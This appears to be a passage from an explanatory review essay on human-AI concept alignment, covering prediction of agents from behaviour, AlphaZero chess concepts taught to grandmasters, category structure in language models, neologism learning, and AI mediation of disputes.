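Later papers differ on whose concepts a system should learn. *GRAIL* (2026) trains an agent to earn rewards while bringing its concepts closer to general meanings taken from a language model. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) defines concept alignment as updating a model on a particular user's concept labels. General meanings are easier to obtain, but they could lead a system to misunderstand someone who uses a word in an unusual way.

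### What behaviour can't reveal

People face the same problem when they try to understand an AI system by watching what it does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can predict a system's choices in a new situation. They assume that the system has a world model and always chooses the best action according to that model.

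Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its current patients. Two-fifths of these patients have healthy blood pressure. The first treatment works for all of that group, and the second works for half. Suppose every patient then starts taking a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Which treatment will the system choose?

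The system's past behaviour doesn't settle this, because neither the system nor the observer has seen how the other three-fifths of patients respond once their blood pressure is healthy. The system may predict that only the second treatment will work for them, in which case it would expect the first to help 40% of all patients and the second to help 80%. Or it may predict that only the first will work for them, which would make the figures 100% and 20%. Both world models fit everything the system has seen and done.

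The observer could predict the system's choice if healthy blood pressure had been more common. Suppose four-fifths of the patients had it, and the first treatment worked for all of them and the second for a quarter of them. With the drug, the first treatment must help at least 80% of all patients and the second at most 40%, so the system will choose the first. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this rule, and show that watching a system in several environments can narrow the range further. But if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, an observer can't rule out any choice.

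They also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system considers its own decisions fair or harmful. Their results don't depend on how the system works inside, so similar limits should apply to an AI system that watches people. People are probably harder to predict, since they often don't choose the best action according to their world model.

### Teaching a machine's chess concepts to grandmasters

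Researchers can examine an AI system's internal representations as well as its behaviour. Chess is convenient for this because people have studied it for centuries and machines play it better than people do. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its representations still matched many human chess concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found only a partial match in another strong chess network. The researchers could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from the network's early layers, but only 50–65% from the deeper layers that make it play so well.

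Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They took positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to a worse one. Inside the network, each position is a long list of numbers, z. The researchers searched for another list, v, mostly made up of zeros, such that at every step

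v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

The product v · z then measures something that AlphaZero's plan had more of than the alternative did. Other positions where the same v separates good plans from bad ones are examples of the concept.

Schut and colleagues tried to teach each of these candidates to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it, and eliminated the 97.6% that were no use for teaching. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than human games did. This second test measures novelty indirectly, because it uses the games people have played rather than everything they know.

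Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
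| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to that central square. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

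The study had no control group, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think such experienced players are less likely than others to be affected. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If that figure describes variation between the 13 concepts, it looks too small, because the pattern of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence would be weaker than it seems.

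The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so it tested whether people could learn to choose moves as AlphaZero does. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces than people do, and that it aims for the best possible play, whereas people also try to exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time. A grandmaster could therefore understand AlphaZero's plan and still choose a simpler one against a tired opponent.

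### Everyday concepts

Machine concepts are harder to find in ordinary language, where there is no score for judging which concept is better. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They grouped the items by how close together each model placed them, then compared these groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the match averaged about 0.55 using each model's best layer. But most models were poor at predicting which items people consider typical of a category, such as robins for birds, with correlations below 0.2.

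Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more efficiently than people, while people keep more nuance. Their measure adds the number of bits a grouping keeps about each item to a penalty for how spread out the groups are. But it calculates spread from distances inside the models, which favors groups formed from those same distances. Unlike the original information bottleneck, the measure also doesn't specify what the groups should help infer, so human categories may look inefficient only because people use them for purposes it leaves out. The study also needed access to the models' internals, so it couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

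### New words for unfamiliar concepts

If machine concepts don't match human ones, existing words may be misleading names for them. In 2017, OpenAI described part of a network as a "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that such a name encourages researchers to assume that the network's concept is the same as theirs. They propose inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

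Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may be able to express a model's concept, but argue that this would be as awkward as describing a house every time you wanted to mention one. They also doubt that larger models will come to share our concepts, because they think systems that surpass people, as AlphaZero did, are likely to move further from those concepts.

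Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model, Gemma-3-4B, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a new word for a concept, such as flattery or one-sentence answers, to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. Across seven such concepts, using the new word moved the model's answers, on average, 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the training examples.

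The researchers then asked the model what the new words meant and tested each description by putting it into a prompt in place of the word. The longer descriptions worked almost as well as the words themselves, at 83%, but even the best single-word synonyms averaged 39%.

Some of the synonyms made no sense to people. The model suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The two models evidently shared an association that people don't have.

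A weakness of the test is that it checks whether a description affects a model in the right way, but not whether it tells a person what the concept is. For the word that meant deliberately wrong answers, the model described incomplete or incoherent answers. That description produced even worse answers than the training examples did, but someone reading it wouldn't learn that the answers were supposed to be wrong. Most of the concepts were also human ones that the researchers had chosen, so the experiment is better evidence that people can teach concepts to models than that people can learn concepts from models.

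*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that no finite vocabulary can capture every internal state of a model exactly, because the states vary continuously while words are discrete. If the states vary in 50 independent ways, halving the average squared error would take about 33 million times as many words. This limit applies to naming each state with a single word. A vocabulary of 50,000 words already allows 2.5 billion two-word combinations, so sentences are much less restricted, if the writer and reader understand the combinations the same way.

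### AI as a mediator between people

An AI system could also translate between two people. Takahashi argues that it should show what each translation leaves out. With a summary, it would list the topics left out. When advising on a decision, it would set out several options and say which problems each would address, set aside, postpone, hide or make worse. People would make the final choice. If such a system passed the repairer's record on to the buyer as "5 out of 10", it would add that this leaves out the order of the trials.

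*What Experts Say vs. What People Hear* (.txtlab, 2026) describes a plan to build something similar for doctors and people recovering from strokes. A doctor may recommend exercises to prevent further harm, while the patient hears an unrealistic demand because he has nobody at home to help him. Simpler wording wouldn't solve this. The system would explain the advice in a way that addresses his concern, and show which parts it kept or reframed and why. The project has no results yet.

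The available trials test more conventional mediation. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with an AI system, which played a customer who says he received the wrong basketball shirt. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had one of 50 untrained human mediators, and some had none. The AI mediators were significantly better than the human ones at reducing negative emotion, and suggested more trade-offs. There was weaker evidence that they helped the two sides find deals good for both.

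The two sides can trade because they value the issues differently. Out of 100 points, the customer gave 57 to getting a refund and 14 to keeping his bad review online. Suppose a seller gives 10 points to avoiding the refund and 70 to getting rid of the review. If she pays and he deletes it, he gets 57 points and she gets 70. If she doesn't pay and he keeps the review up, he gets 14 and she gets 10. They can make this deal while still disagreeing about whether he received the wrong shirt. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help people reach a bargain, but it doesn't show that AI can help them understand each other's world models.

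*ProMediate* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. It gives an AI mediator top marks for noticing subtle differences in how people see a situation before those differences lead to conflict. It also gives marks for correcting faulty reasoning, which requires the mediator to judge whose reasoning is faulty. A mediator that assumed the machine had a fixed success rate might tell the repairer he was seeing patterns in chance results. One that tracked the order of the trials might tell the buyer she had ignored the most important evidence.

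A mediator therefore has its own targets, representations and weights, even if it is instructed to be neutral. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, one model rated from 1 to 10 how much each moment needed intervention, and the mediator spoke only when the rating was above 7. The researchers listed "unreasonable demands" as one reason to intervene, which left the model to decide which demands were unreasonable.

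Choosing even a simple rule for finding a compromise means deciding how much weight to give one person's large disappointment compared with several people's small ones. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) reports simulations in which AI mediators wrote compromise texts, and evaluates the texts partly by their average distance from each participant's ideal text. Suppose three members of a club have to agree on a fee, and two want €0 while the third wants €900. Minimizing the average distance from their wishes gives a fee of €0, minimizing the average squared distance gives €300, and minimizing the largest distance gives €450, although all three rules treat the members alike.

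Takahashi accepts that no AI mediator can be fully neutral. He or she proposes that the mediator examine its own tendencies and that outsiders audit it, for example by comparing its answers to different groups of users. Both checks are needed because a mediator can't report an omission it has no record of. If it had kept only the count of successes, it could not detect that the order was missing. An auditor who asked only the buyer's question would also miss this, so at least one auditor needs to ask the repairer's question.
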